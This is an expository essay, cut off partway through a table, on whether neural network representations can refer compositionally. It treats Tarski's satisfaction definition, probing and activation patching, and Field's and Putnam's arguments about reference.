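# Whether the Representations Learned by Neural Networks Can Refer Compositionally, as Formal Languages Do

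## What the question asks

Anyone who knows what "2", "3" and "+" stand for can work out what "(2+3)+2" stands for, even if they have never seen the whole string before. The part in brackets stands for five, and five plus two is seven. A language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, turns the same string into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The model's design includes no rules for which object a vector stands for, or for what two vectors stand for once the model has combined them. The question is whether networks learn such rules in training anyway, or whether their designers could require them to. Philosophers have argued over versions of this question since the 1980s, and over the last decade researchers have begun to look for evidence inside trained networks.

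### Terms and what they refer to

A formal language is a set of expressions built from a fixed list of symbols by exact grammatical rules. Arithmetic notation is a small example. Its rules allow "(2+3)+2" and exclude "+)2(", regardless of what the symbols mean. Logicians call an expression that picks out an object a term. "2" and "(2+3)+2" are terms, whereas "2+3=5" is a claim, which is true or false. Reference is the relation between a term and the object it picks out.

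The German logician Gottlob Frege extended the idea from names to sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), a name in Frege's artificial language refers to an object, and a predicate such as "conquered" refers to a function that takes two objects and returns a truth value. This function returns true for Caesar and Gaul, and false for Cicero and Gaul. Frege held that the sentence as a whole refers to this truth value.

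Frege also distinguished a name's reference from its sense, which is roughly the way the name presents its object. "Cicero" and "Tully" refer to the same Roman orator, but "Cicero is Cicero" is trivial, while "Cicero is Tully" can be informative. On Frege's account, this is because the two names differ in sense. The distinction carries over to networks, where two different internal states may stand for the same thing but have different effects.

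The principle of compositionality is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, point out that Frege never formulated the principle himself. His student Rudolf Carnap did, and named it after him. Whether the principle holds can depend on whether "meaning" is read as reference or as something finer. "Cicero is Cicero" and "Caesar conquered Gaul" are both true, but only the first stays true with "necessarily" in front. So in a language with that word, the truth values of the parts don't always determine the truth value of the whole.

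Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form. Let F be a rule of grammar that builds an expression out of the expressions e₁ to eₖ, and let m be the function that gives every expression its meaning. The language is compositional if, for every such F, there is an operation G on meanings for which

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

In the arithmetic case, m is reference, F joins two terms with a plus sign and encloses the result in brackets, and G is addition. So m("(2+3)") is m("2") plus m("3"), which is five. A term can therefore be replaced by any other with the same reference without changing what the whole expression refers to. For example, replacing "3" with "(1+2)" gives "(2+(1+2))", which still refers to five. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth extends the method to languages with variables and words such as "all" and "some".

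### Why finite minds and machines seem to need such rules

Arithmetic notation has no longest term, because putting brackets around any term and writing "+2" after it makes a longer one. Ten digits and a few rules are enough to pair every term with its number, which no finite list could do. Davidson made the same point about natural languages at the start of *Truth and Meaning*, arguing that without an account of how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words, we cannot explain how anyone learns a language from a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules. He thought language must have a recursive structure, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* defines as one built by starting from base elements and repeatedly applying a procedure to its own results.

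Philosophers call this ability to understand indefinitely many new sentences productivity. A related argument starts from systematicity, the fact that people who understand some sentences can generally understand their recombinations. For example, someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will also understand "the dog is awake". It is less clear how far this pattern extends, since someone may understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" but not "within a watch".

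Both arguments infer compositionality as the best explanation of an ability, so they fail if a better explanation is found. *Davidson on learnable languages* (1978) argues that Davidson did not show that a theory of this kind is needed to explain language learning or productivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more specific rival explanation, which goes back to Stephen Schiffer among others. On this account, a finite speaker needs a finite procedure for computing what a new sentence means, but the procedure may use the words themselves as well as their meanings. The meanings of the parts may then not be enough to determine the meaning of the whole.

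Language models have made the dispute more concrete because they handle sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. If they do this without anything like a compositional semantics, then handling new sentences is weaker evidence of such a semantics than Davidson's readers supposed, in people as well as in machines.

### What a language model has in place of terms

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. At this point "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them in two steps.

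One step, attention, moves information between positions in the text. Many attention heads work in parallel, and each computes three further vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. A head compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the head passes to the first position. In Russin and colleagues' example, the query at a verb matches the key at its direct object, and the value carries the content, such as the information that the object is "John". The other step uses a small network, the multilayer perceptron, to transform the vector at each position separately.

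Each step adds its result to the vector that was already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + perceptron output,

so that the vector at any layer is the original one plus everything that the layers below have contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the top, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers that govern all these steps so that the predictions improve. The designers do not specify what the queries, keys and values should carry, and nobody tells the model what any vector is supposed to stand for.

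In a formal language, the numeral "2" contributes the number two wherever it occurs, but in a transformer the vector for "bank" soon depends on the neighbouring words. Pavlick (2021) notes in *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning* that the shift to context-dependent vectors led many researchers to ask whether such models have a recognisable lexicon, meaning a stock of units that stay the same from one sentence to the next.

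The other difference is that a formal language has its symbols listed in advance, whereas researchers have to find a network's symbols. Single neurons, the individual numbers in a vector, are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers look instead for directions in vector space, on the hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a direction and that the network adds several directions together in one vector. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A representation, then, is an internal state (usually a vector or a direction) that someone takes to carry content, and evidence is needed to show whether it does.

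### Probes and interventions

Researchers gather that evidence mainly in two ways. The first is to train a probe, a small model, often a simple linear classifier, that reads some property off a network's vectors. To test for grammatical number, for example, a researcher collects the vectors for many nouns, labels each as singular or plural, trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the vectors contain information about number.

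A probe may succeed only because it has memorised which words carry which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give words random labels (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). If the probe learns the random labels just as well, its success is little evidence about the network. Even a probe that passes this check does not show whether the network uses the information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not represent it.

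In an intervention, researchers change a network's internal state and record the effect on its output. The crudest kind, ablation, switches off some neurons. Activation patching is more precise, and Millière and Buckner explain it with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component held information the model was using to answer.

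The two methods can disagree widely. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that decodes true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model. The experiment split the activations into many features and ranked them twice, once by their alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that scored high on both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for the same number of features that scored high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for features picked at random.

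Patching can also succeed where probing fails. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but patching had no effect. So a failed probe does not prove that a network lacks a representation, and a successful patch does not by itself show what information the patched vector carried.

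Millière and Buckner take three criteria from mainstream philosophical theories of representation: a state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Probes provide evidence about the first criterion, and interventions provide evidence about the second. The third is harder to test, because a state can be wrong only if it is already about something.

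### Three questions

Whether a network's representations "refer compositionally" is really three questions.

Part of the question is whether any vector or direction in the network refers to something, such as the number three or Paris, independently of the label an engineer gives it. This is the problem of grounding. Compositionality has no bearing on it, because Montague's equation takes the meanings of the simple expressions as given.

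Another question is whether the reference of a whole depends by rule on the reference of its parts. The principle of compositionality alone rules out almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Theo Janssen that nearly any assignment of meanings to expressions can be made compositional by rewriting the grammar, and one by Wlodek Zadrozny that the same can be done by replacing the meanings of the simple expressions with new ones that encode the old. This matters little for arithmetic, whose grammar and numerals are settled in advance, but it is a practical problem for networks. An analyst who is free to choose both what counts as a part and what each part means can describe almost any system as compositional, so a claim of compositional reference is informative only if something independent constrains those choices.

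The last question is whether the system itself contains or follows the rule. Russin and colleagues retell an example from the British philosopher Gareth Evans that shows why this is a separate question. A language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker has learned what each name and each predicate contributes, while another has learned the hundred sentences one at a time, as a list. They agree on every sentence, and the language has a compositional semantics in both cases, but only the first speaker uses it. Evans thought that evidence could distinguish the two speakers. One could introduce a new name in a single sentence and test whether the speaker then understands that name with the other predicates. One could also, in principle, look inside the speaker's head, which is roughly what researchers try to do with networks when they use probes and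 interventions.

A system may pass one of these tests and fail another. A pocket calculator follows the rules of addition, and its answer depends on the numerals entered, but it is debatable whether anything in its circuits refers to a number independently of the people who read the display. A network might have states that do refer to cities and countries and still answer questions about capitals from a memorised list. Or its outputs might fit a compositional rule in every case tried, while the process that produces them is a patchwork that fails on longer expressions.

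The methods bear on some of the three more than others. Suppose a researcher finds what looks like the vector for "3" in a model computing "(2+3)+2" and replaces it with the vector for "5", and the answer changes from 7 to 9. That would be some evidence that the model computes the whole from its parts, and better evidence if the same replacement worked in many other sums. It would not settle what the vector refers to, because the answer would change in the same way if the vector stood for the written numeral "3" rather than the number.

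## How a satisfaction definition fixes what terms refer to

In "(2+3)+2" every part has a fixed referent, and the rules only have to combine those referents. A language that can make claims about everyone or every number is harder to handle because it needs variables, and a variable such as "x" has no referent of its own. The logician Alfred Tarski showed how to handle variables in his 1933 definition of truth. In 1956 he and Robert Vaught revised it into the form logicians now use, where reference and truth are relative to a structure. A structure consists of a domain of objects, an object for each name, a function for each function symbol and a set of objects for each predicate.

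### Why a list is not enough

In *Tarski's theory of truth*, Speaks (2005) approaches the definition through a series of simpler languages. If a language has only a hundred sentences, the theorist can list each one with the condition under which it is true. Adding "not" and "and" makes the number of sentences infinite, but the list and one rule for each new word cover them all.

This method fails once the language has an expression like "the mother of", which can be applied to the terms it forms. As in arithmetic, there is then no longest term, so the theorist can't list even the simple sentences (those that contain no shorter sentence), such as "the mother of Bob is nice". The theorist needs a rule for the reference of complex terms, from which the truth conditions of the simple sentences follow.

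Words like "something" and "everyone" cause a different problem. One could define "something is red" as true if replacing "something" with some name makes a true sentence, but Speaks points out that this works only if every object has a name. If only the short people in a group had names, "someone is tall" would be false even if half the group were tall. Adding names doesn't always help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) notes that there are more sets of natural numbers than names in the languages Tarski considered, even when those languages have infinitely many names.

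Tarski's solution was to leave the variable in place and let it stand for one object after another. An assignment is a function that gives each variable an object from the domain. If an assignment gives Bryan to "x", then "x" works as a name for Bryan, but only under that assignment.

### The clauses

In *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, Field (1972) sets out the definition for a language with names, variables, one-place function symbols, one-place predicates, and signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "for all" (∀). In this language, a term is a name, a variable, or a function symbol applied to a term. A formula is a predicate applied to a term, or has the form ¬F, F ∧ G or ∀x F, where F and G are formulas. A variable is free in a formula if no "∀" governs it, so "x" is free in Tall(x) but not in ∀x Tall(x). A sentence is a formula without free variables.

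With some changes of notation, and with the structure made explicit, Field's clauses are as follows. Three of them settle what a term denotes, or refers to, under an assignment s:

- **D1.** A variable denotes the object that s gives it.
- **D2.** A name denotes the object that the structure gives it, whatever s is.
- **D3.** f(t) denotes the result of applying the function for f to the object that t denotes under s.

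Four more settle when s satisfies a formula:

- **F1.** s satisfies P(t) if and only if the object that t denotes under s is in the set for P.
- **F2.** s satisfies ¬F if and only if s does not satisfy F.
- **F3.** s satisfies F ∧ G if and only if s satisfies F and s satisfies G.
- **F4.** s satisfies ∀x F if and only if F is satisfied by every assignment that differs from s at most in what it gives to x.

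A sentence is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it.

Clause F4 replaces the search through names. Logicians call the assignments it mentions the x-variants of s. Together, these assignments give "x" every object in the domain as a value, whether or not the object has a name, while all the other variables keep the values s gives them.

Tarski and Field use infinite sequences of objects as assignments, with the first object going to the first variable, the second to the second, and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* shows why order matters with the example "x is a larger city than y", which ⟨London, Manchester⟩ satisfies and ⟨Manchester, London⟩ does not. The sequences are infinite so that they have enough places for any formula, since a formula is finite but there is no limit to how many variables it may contain.

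Field also allows for terms that denote nothing, such as "the father of" applied to something that has no father. On his version of F1, a sentence that applies a predicate to such a term is not true, so by F2 its negation is true. Such terms do not arise if every function symbol stands for a function that has a value for every object in the domain, as in the example below.

D2, D3 and F1 all assume that the names, function symbols and predicates already stand for something, and Field's main criticism of Tarski is about this assumption.

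### Four people

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) uses four people to illustrate a test for language models. The four people, with their friendships and enmities, make a convenient structure once we add a set for the predicate "Tall".

| Person | Friend | Enemy | Tall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Christina | Dana | no |
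| Bryan | Dana | Christina | yes |
| Christina | Amber | Bryan | no |
| Dana | Bryan | Amber | yes |

The language has the names amber, bryan, christina and dana, the function symbols friend and enemy, and the predicate Tall. To find what enemy(friend(amber)) denotes, we work from the inside out. The name amber denotes Amber by D2. It follows by D3 that friend(amber) denotes Amber's friend, Christina, and that the whole term denotes Christina's enemy, Bryan. No step uses an assignment, so the term denotes Bryan under all of them.

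The term friend(enemy(amber)) also denotes Bryan, because Amber's enemy is Dana and Dana's friend is Bryan. The order of "friend" and "enemy" makes no difference in this structure, whoever one starts from, so someone who always read the two words in the wrong order would still get every such question right. To test whether a system respects the order, a researcher therefore needs a structure in which the two orders lead to different people.

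The denotation of a term containing a variable can depend on the assignment s. If s assigns Dana to "x", then friend(x) denotes Bryan. If s assigns Amber to "x", it denotes Christina. Whether s satisfies Tall(enemy(x)) likewise depends on which of the four people it assigns to "x". Amber's enemy is Dana and Christina's is Bryan, and both are tall. Bryan's enemy is Christina and Dana's is Amber, and neither is tall. So s satisfies Tall(enemy(x)) exactly when it assigns Amber or Christina to "x".

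Now take the claim that everyone tall has a tall friend. The language has no sign for "if", but it can express the claim as "no one is tall without having a tall friend":

∀x ¬(Tall(x) ∧ ¬Tall(friend(x))).

By F4, an assignment satisfies this sentence if all its x-variants satisfy the part after "∀x". The table shows how that part works out for each value of "x".

| Value of x | Tall(x) | friend(x) | Tall(friend(x)) | Tall(x) ∧ ¬Tall(friend(x)) | ¬(Tall(x) ∧ ¬Tall(friend(x))) |
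|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | no | Christina | no | no | yes |
| Bryan | yes | Dana | yes | no | yes |
| Christina | no | Amber | no | no | yes |
| Dana | yes | Bryan | yes | no | yes |

The last column has "yes" in every row, so the sentence is true. Replacing "friend" with "enemy" makes it false, because Bryan is tall and his enemy Christina is not. Changing the structure can also make the original sentence false. If the tall people were Amber and Bryan, Amber would be tall but have a friend who is not. This would change only the set for "Tall", not the sentence or the clauses.

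The formula ∀y ¬(Tall(x) ∧ ¬Tall(y)), which means "if x is tall, then everyone is", shows why a variant may change only one variable. If s assigns Bryan to "x", F4 keeps "x" fixed while "y" ranges over the four people. The formula is then false, because Bryan is tall and Amber is not. If s assigns Amber to "x", the formula is true, because Amber is not tall. By the same reasoning, it is true of Christina and false of Dana. If variants could also change "x", the formula would have the same truth value whatever s assigned to "x".

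### Why satisfaction comes before truth

*The Semantic Conception of Truth* (Tarski, 1944) explains why truth can't, in general, be defined by the simpler method of working up directly from short sentences to long ones. The parts of a compound sentence are not always sentences themselves. For example, ∀x Tall(x) contains Tall(x), which is neither true nor false until something specifies who "x" is. So the truth value of the whole can't come from the truth value of its part.

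Suppose we count an open formula, meaning one with free variables, as true if it holds of everyone and as false otherwise. Then the truth value of the part no longer fixes the truth value of the whole, as negation shows. Tall(x) is false because Amber isn't tall, and its negation, ¬Tall(x), is also false because Bryan is tall. Tall(x) ∧ ¬Tall(x) is false too, since it holds of no one, but its negation is true. The truth value of a negation depends on whom the original formula fails for, and calling the formula false means only that it fails for someone.

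Tarski mentions an intuitive explanation of satisfaction, in which snow satisfies "x is white" because "snow is white" is true. He could not use this as his definition because he wanted to define truth in terms of satisfaction, which would have made the definition circular. Instead, he first said which objects satisfy the simplest formulas, then gave the conditions under which objects satisfy compound ones.

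Truth is a special case of satisfaction. Whether an assignment satisfies a formula depends only on the objects it gives to the formula's free variables. A sentence has no free variables, so either every assignment satisfies it or none does. Field therefore lets the last step of the definition read "for some (or all)" assignments.

### In what sense the definition is compositional

Wilfrid Hodges, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, calls the definition compositional, with one reservation. He means that the assignments satisfying a compound formula are determined by the grammatical rule that builds it from its immediate parts and by the classes of assignments that satisfy those parts. This has the form of Montague's equation if m(F) is the class of assignments that satisfy F. The operation for "¬" takes a class to the assignments outside it, and the operation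 for "∧" takes two classes to their overlap. The operation for "∀x" keeps an assignment only if all its x-variants are also in the class.

None of these operations depends on how the parts are worded. Hodges thinks people miss this when they describe satisfaction merely as "defined recursively". A recursive procedure might use the wording of each part, as in Schiffer's rival explanation of how speakers understand new sentences, and it would then not be compositional in this sense.

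In the example, Tall(x) holds of Bryan and Dana. Tall(friend(x)) also holds of just those two, because Bryan and Dana are friends only with each other, as are Amber and Christina. The two formulas differ in wording and structure, but the same assignments satisfy both, so either can replace the other in any sentence of the language without changing its truth value. For instance, replacing Tall(friend(x)) with Tall(x) turns "everyone tall has a tall friend" into "everyone tall is tall", and both are true. Tall(enemy(x)) holds of Amber and Christina, so using it as the replacement gives "everyone tall has a tall enemy", which is false.

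Hodges's reservation concerns the 1933 paper, which defines the relation "a satisfies F" and never mentions the class of all assignments that satisfy F. According to the linguist Barbara Partee, Tarski preferred in conversation not to call that definition compositional. Hodges thinks the missing class is probably the main reason. But the relation determines the class, and Tarski had already used classes in an early variant of the definition in a 1931 paper. He preferred the relation in 1933 because it required less set theory. The reservation therefore seems to be about how Tarski wrote the definition, and it gives no reason to doubt that the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole.

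Hodges adds that these classes contain only the information needed to determine the truth values of sentences. If two formulas differ in which assignments satisfy them, then some sentence changes its truth value when one formula replaces the other, as happened with Tall(friend(x)) and Tall(enemy(x)). Logicians call a semantics with this property fully abstract.

A network with this kind of semantics would need more than a state for each person. A state that stands for Bryan could serve as the value of enemy(friend(amber)). But the value of Tall(enemy(x)) has to separate the people who satisfy the formula from those who do not, so no state that stands for a single person or a single truth value could be that value.

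### From the recursion to an explicit definition

F2 explains satisfaction for ¬F in terms of satisfaction for F. This isn't circular, since F is shorter and the process ends with formulas that F1 covers. But the clauses as they stand don't provide a phrase that can replace "satisfies" without containing it. Tarski wanted a definition that would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on his life and work, this was because mathematicians distrusted notions like truth, which had led to paradoxes. Adding axioms for "true" as a new basic term might have reintroduced a paradox. An explicit definition in terms of ordinary mathematics is consistent if the mathematics is.

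The conversion uses the clauses as a test. A relation S between assignments and formulas is called a satisfaction relation if it meets F1 to F4 for every formula. For example, S must hold between s and F ∧ G exactly when it holds between s and F and between s and G. One can prove that there is exactly one such relation.

The proof that there is at most one satisfaction relation goes by induction on the length of formulas. Suppose that S and S′ both pass the test. They agree on formulas like Tall(enemy(x)), because F1 determines from the structure alone which assignments satisfy them. If they agree on F for every assignment, they agree on ¬F, and likewise for conjunctions. They also agree on ∀x F, because under F4 whether s satisfies ∀x F depends only on which x-variants of s satisfy F. The induction has to cover every assignment at once because this last step requires agreement about all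 the x-variants of s, not just s itself. Proving that there is at least one satisfaction relation takes some further set theory.

Hodges then defines "s satisfies F" to mean that at least one satisfaction relation holds between s and F. Tarski's 1933 definition instead requires every satisfaction relation to hold between them. Since there is exactly one satisfaction relation, the two definitions are equivalent.

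Once the structure assigns referents to the names, function symbols and predicates, the clauses therefore determine what every other term refers to and whether each sentence is true or false.

### What the definition asks of a language

Tarski held that the problem of defining truth has a precise meaning only for a language whose structure someone has specified exactly, including which strings count as sentences. He thought one could at best replace all or part of a spoken language with an exact language that differs from it as little as possible. The same requirement would apply to a network, but researchers first have to find the network's expressions.

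In 1933 Tarski also assumed that the form of an expression settles its sense, so that a name refers to the same thing whenever anyone uses it. But ordinary words often mean different things in different uses. In Field's example, one speaker may say "John takes grass" to report that John Smith smokes marijuana, and another may say it to report that John Jones steals lawn material. Field suggests applying the clauses to single occurrences of expressions. An occurrence of ¬F is then true if the occurrence of F inside it is not true, regardless of what other speakers mean by the same words.

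Field's suggestion also bears on transformers, where the vector for "bank" changes with the words around it. If reference belongs to occurrences, a vector needs a referent only at its own position in its own text, and the rules for combining referents can stay the same throughout. Field leaves it to a separate theory to explain why one occurrence refers to a riverbank and another to a financial institution.

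Field observes that adding a name to the language requires no change to the clauses if they are about names in general rather than a particular list. Suppose Dana's friends start calling her Dee. Once dee denotes Dana, friend(dee) denotes Bryan, Tall(friend(dee)) is true, and every longer expression containing dee also has a referent or truth condition. Evans's test with a new name checks whether a speaker's understanding extends in the same way.

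### Object language and metalanguage

The clauses are written in English with some mathematical notation, but the expressions they describe belong to the small language of amber, friend and Tall. Tarski called the language being discussed the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. The same language can be the metalanguage in one discussion and the object language in another. A logician who wanted to define truth for the English of the clauses would treat that English as the object language and would need a further metalanguage.

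The metalanguage has to contain the object language or a translation of it, and it needs a name for every sentence of the object language. Tarski required both because of the test he set for a definition of truth. An adequate definition must imply, for each sentence, an equivalence like

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white,

with a name of the sentence on the left and the sentence itself, or its translation, on the right. The clauses above pass this test. For Tall(friend(bryan)), D2 and D3 imply that friend(bryan) denotes Bryan's friend. F1 then implies that the sentence is true if and only if Bryan's friend is in the set for "Tall", which is to say, if and only if Bryan's friend is tall.

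F3 may look suspicious because it uses "and" to explain "∧". Tarski discussed a related objection in 1944, that a definition of truth using "and" and "if" seems circular because logic books explain those words with "true" and "false". He replied that a logical system leaves such words undefined or defines them through one another, never through "true". This removes the circle, but it also shows that the clauses presuppose an understanding of these words, so nobody could learn what "and" means from F3.

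The small language cannot describe its own semantics. It has a name for Amber but none for the expression "amber", and it cannot express the claim that "amber" denotes Amber. The words "denotes", "satisfies" and "assignment" belong to the language the theorist uses to describe it. Its sentences are still true or false, so a system can have a compositional semantics without containing a statement of that semantics.

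### Why a rich language cannot define its own truth

Tarski proved that adding words to a language does not always enable it to include its own semantics. The difficulty comes from the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true. He concluded that a language leads to contradiction if it obeys ordinary logic, can name its own sentences, and contains a word "true" for which all the equivalences of the kind above hold. He was not willing to give up ordinary logic, so he gave up the idea of a language with its own truth predicate.

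The sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel had found a way to give each expression of arithmetic a code number, so that some formulas about numbers are in effect about expressions. Suppose that arithmetic contained a formula True(x) that held of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. One could then write a formula Q(x) that holds of a number n exactly when n is the code of a formula with one free variable and that formula is not true of n.

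Q(x) is a formula of arithmetic, so it has a code number, q. By the way Q was built, Q(q) is true exactly when the formula with code q is not true of q. That formula is Q(x), so Q(q) is true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. Arithmetic can express the coding and the substitution, so the supposed formula True(x) cannot exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the version that Tarski proved in 1933, which concerned a general theory of classes. His metalanguage then had no more mathematical power than that theory, and he concluded that his method could not define truth for the theory. In a 1935 postscript, he allowed stronger metalanguages and found that they could define truth for the theory, though none could define its own truth. In his terms, the metalanguage must be "essentially richer" than the object language, and defining truth for the metalanguage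 requires a still richer language.

The theorem implies that no computer program can decide which arithmetical sentences are true, and neither can a neural network that runs as one, however large it is. Arithmetic can define any set of numbers for which a program can always work out whether a given number belongs. If a program could decide which arithmetical sentences are true, arithmetic could therefore define the set of codes of the true sentences, which the theorem shows is impossible. The definition gives every sentence of arithmetic a truth value, but F4 involves infinitely many numbers, and there is no general method for finding that value.

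Terms are easier because D1 to D3 never mention more than one assignment. In arithmetic, these clauses give a procedure for finding the referent of any term without variables in finitely many steps. The truth value of any sentence without "∀" can also be found in finitely many steps, and in the four-person structure even "∀" requires only a finite check. Tarski's theorem therefore does not prevent a network from computing the reference of terms according to the clauses, though the network is still limited by its size and running time.

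## What fixes the reference of the simplest words

To work out that enemy(friend(amber)) denotes Bryan, we had to know which person "amber" denotes and which functions "friend" and "enemy" stand for, and the structure specified these. But German speakers were never given such a structure. Something about the way they use the word "Deutschland" must make it stand for Germany, and Field criticizes Tarski's definition for leaving this out.

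### Two ways to write the clause for names

Field compares two versions of the definition. In the version he prefers, the clause for names is that a name denotes what it denotes, whatever the assignment. This is trivially true and leaves "denotes" unexplained. Field calls the unexplained relation primitive denotation. It holds between a name and its bearer, between a predicate and the things it applies to, and between a function symbol such as "father of" and the pairs of people it relates. The other clauses use primitive denotation to explain the truth of sentences and the reference of complex terms.

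Tarski's own version has a separate entry for each simple word and relies on translation. "Deutschland" denotes Germany, "Frankreich" denotes France, and so on. The finished definition contains no semantic words, as Tarski intended. He would not use any semantic concept that he had not already reduced to other concepts, because he thought it would otherwise be difficult to reconcile semantics with physicalism, the doctrine that physical facts can in principle explain all the others.

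Field is also a physicalist, but he doesn't think a list can do this job, and he uses an example from chemistry to explain why. An element's valence is a whole number that indicates how it combines with other elements. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have defined valence with a table that gave +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur, and a number for every other element. Even if every entry had been correct, the table would not have explained why potassium has a valence of +1. Scientists explained that in the early twentieth century from the physical properties of atoms. If they had failed, the table would not have reconciled valence with physics.

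The comparison also shows why Field admires Tarski's clauses for complex expressions. Chemists assign valences to some groups of atoms as well as to single elements, and a group's valence depends on the valences of its elements and on how they fit together. Rules for working out a group's valence would be informative about chemistry even if nobody could explain the valences of the elements. Tarski's clauses are informative in the same way. But Field argues that subtracting the version with "denotes" from Tarski's full theory leaves only three lists, one each for names, predicates and function symbols. By Tarski's standard, he adds, one could make witchcraft compatible with physicalism by listing every witch with her victims, as long as the number of spells was finite.

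A list also has limitations that an explanation would not have. It needs a new entry whenever someone introduces a name, whereas the general clause covered dee as soon as it denoted Dana. A list doesn't help us work out what would have been true if people had used "Germany" for France, because it pairs the word with Germany regardless of how anyone uses it. A list for one language also doesn't explain what it means for a word to denote different things in different languages.

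On Field's account, Tarski reduced truth to primitive reference but did not explain primitive reference. If Field is right, a researcher who matches a network's vectors with people one by one has made a list like Tarski's. The list may be accurate, but it doesn't explain what makes a vector stand for Amber.

### Whether anyone owes an explanation

Field considers a reply that he attributes to the philosopher W. V. Quine. On this view, we learn the word "true" by learning to accept equivalences such as Tarski's "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white," and similar equivalences make "denotes" clear. To ask for more would be to try to connect our conceptual scheme to reality from outside that scheme.

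Field answers that the demand comes from inside science. Suppose a woman has two sons, and only one has haemophilia. Geneticists could say that one ovum contained the gene and the other did not, but they also looked for a chemical difference between the two ova. The word "gene" was perfectly clear before they found that difference, but its clarity did not show that genes were compatible with physics. Field thinks the same holds for "denotes", though he allows that an approximate reduction may be enough, as it is for valence.

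Glen Hoffmann reports in *The Semantic Theory of Truth: Field's Incompleteness Objection* that Field later dropped the objection when he became a deflationist. Deflationists hold that equivalences such as "'Amber' denotes Amber" are all there is to know about truth and reference, so no underlying relation is needed to make them true. But these equivalences only cover words we already use. To extend them to a foreign language we need a translation, and a network's vectors are not words of English. A deflationist who wants to discuss what a vector denotes must therefore first pair it with an English word, and the question of what makes that pairing correct is close to Field's original question.

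McDowell (1978), in *Physicalism and Primitive Denotation*, gave a different answer, which Davidson had reached independently. As Hoffmann describes it, they accept some form of physicalism but deny that reference needs a physical explanation. They hold that words have meaning only through the sentences, or the whole language, in which they occur. On this view, a theorist posits reference to account for the meanings of sentences, and there is nothing more to know about reference than how it does that. Applied to a network, this would mean testing an assignment of referents by what it implies about whole outputs, and nobody could reasonably demand separate proof that a particular vector refers to Amber.

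Hoffmann grants that words may get their meaning from sentences, but he denies that this makes reference a mere posit. Physicists use atoms to explain how larger things behave, and smaller particles to explain atoms. Reference could likewise help explain what sentences mean and still need an explanation itself.

*The Philosophical Problem of Truth-Of* (1975), a reply to Field in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, argues that he either picks the wrong problem or describes it misleadingly. Physicalism does not require every acceptable relation to correspond to a single physical relation. For example, "x bonds with or dissolves in y" picks out no significant physical relation, but physicalists can accept it because each case of bonding and each case of dissolving has a physical explanation. Reference may also work differently in different speakers, just as two adding machines can produce the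 same sums by different methods.

The same paper nevertheless gives a good argument that reference needs explaining. If someone asks why "Red x" is true of blood, a natural answer is that blood is red. But we could construct a language in which "Red x" applies to liquids, and the right answer there would be that blood is a liquid. The blood is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from a relation that the makers of the new language set up between the expression and liquids. That relation needs an explanation even if no single physical relation underlies all reference. For a network, Field's demand would then be weaker but would still apply. It would be enough to explain what links this network's states to their objects, even if the explanation didn't extend to people or other networks. A list that only paired states with objects would not meet the demand.

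### Swapping people in the interpretation

On McDowell's view, the main question is how much the sentences of a language reveal about the reference of its words. An argument associated with Hilary Putnam suggests that they reveal very little. Putnam proved the result in an appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), but Williams's *The Inscrutability of Reference* (2005) lists versions going back to 1964, including one by Field.

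Using the four people from the previous section, we can swap Amber and Bryan throughout the interpretation, putting each wherever the other appeared. This changes what some of the words stand for but not the people themselves, so Amber's friend is still Christina. The table shows the new interpretation and another in which Christina and Dana are also swapped. A dash between two people means that the function takes each of them to the other.

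| Symbol | Original | Amber and Bryan swapped | Christina and Dana swapped as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| amber | Amber | Bryan | Bryan |
| bryan | Bryan | Amber | Amber |
| christina | Christina | Christina | Dana |
| dana | Dana | Dana | Christina |
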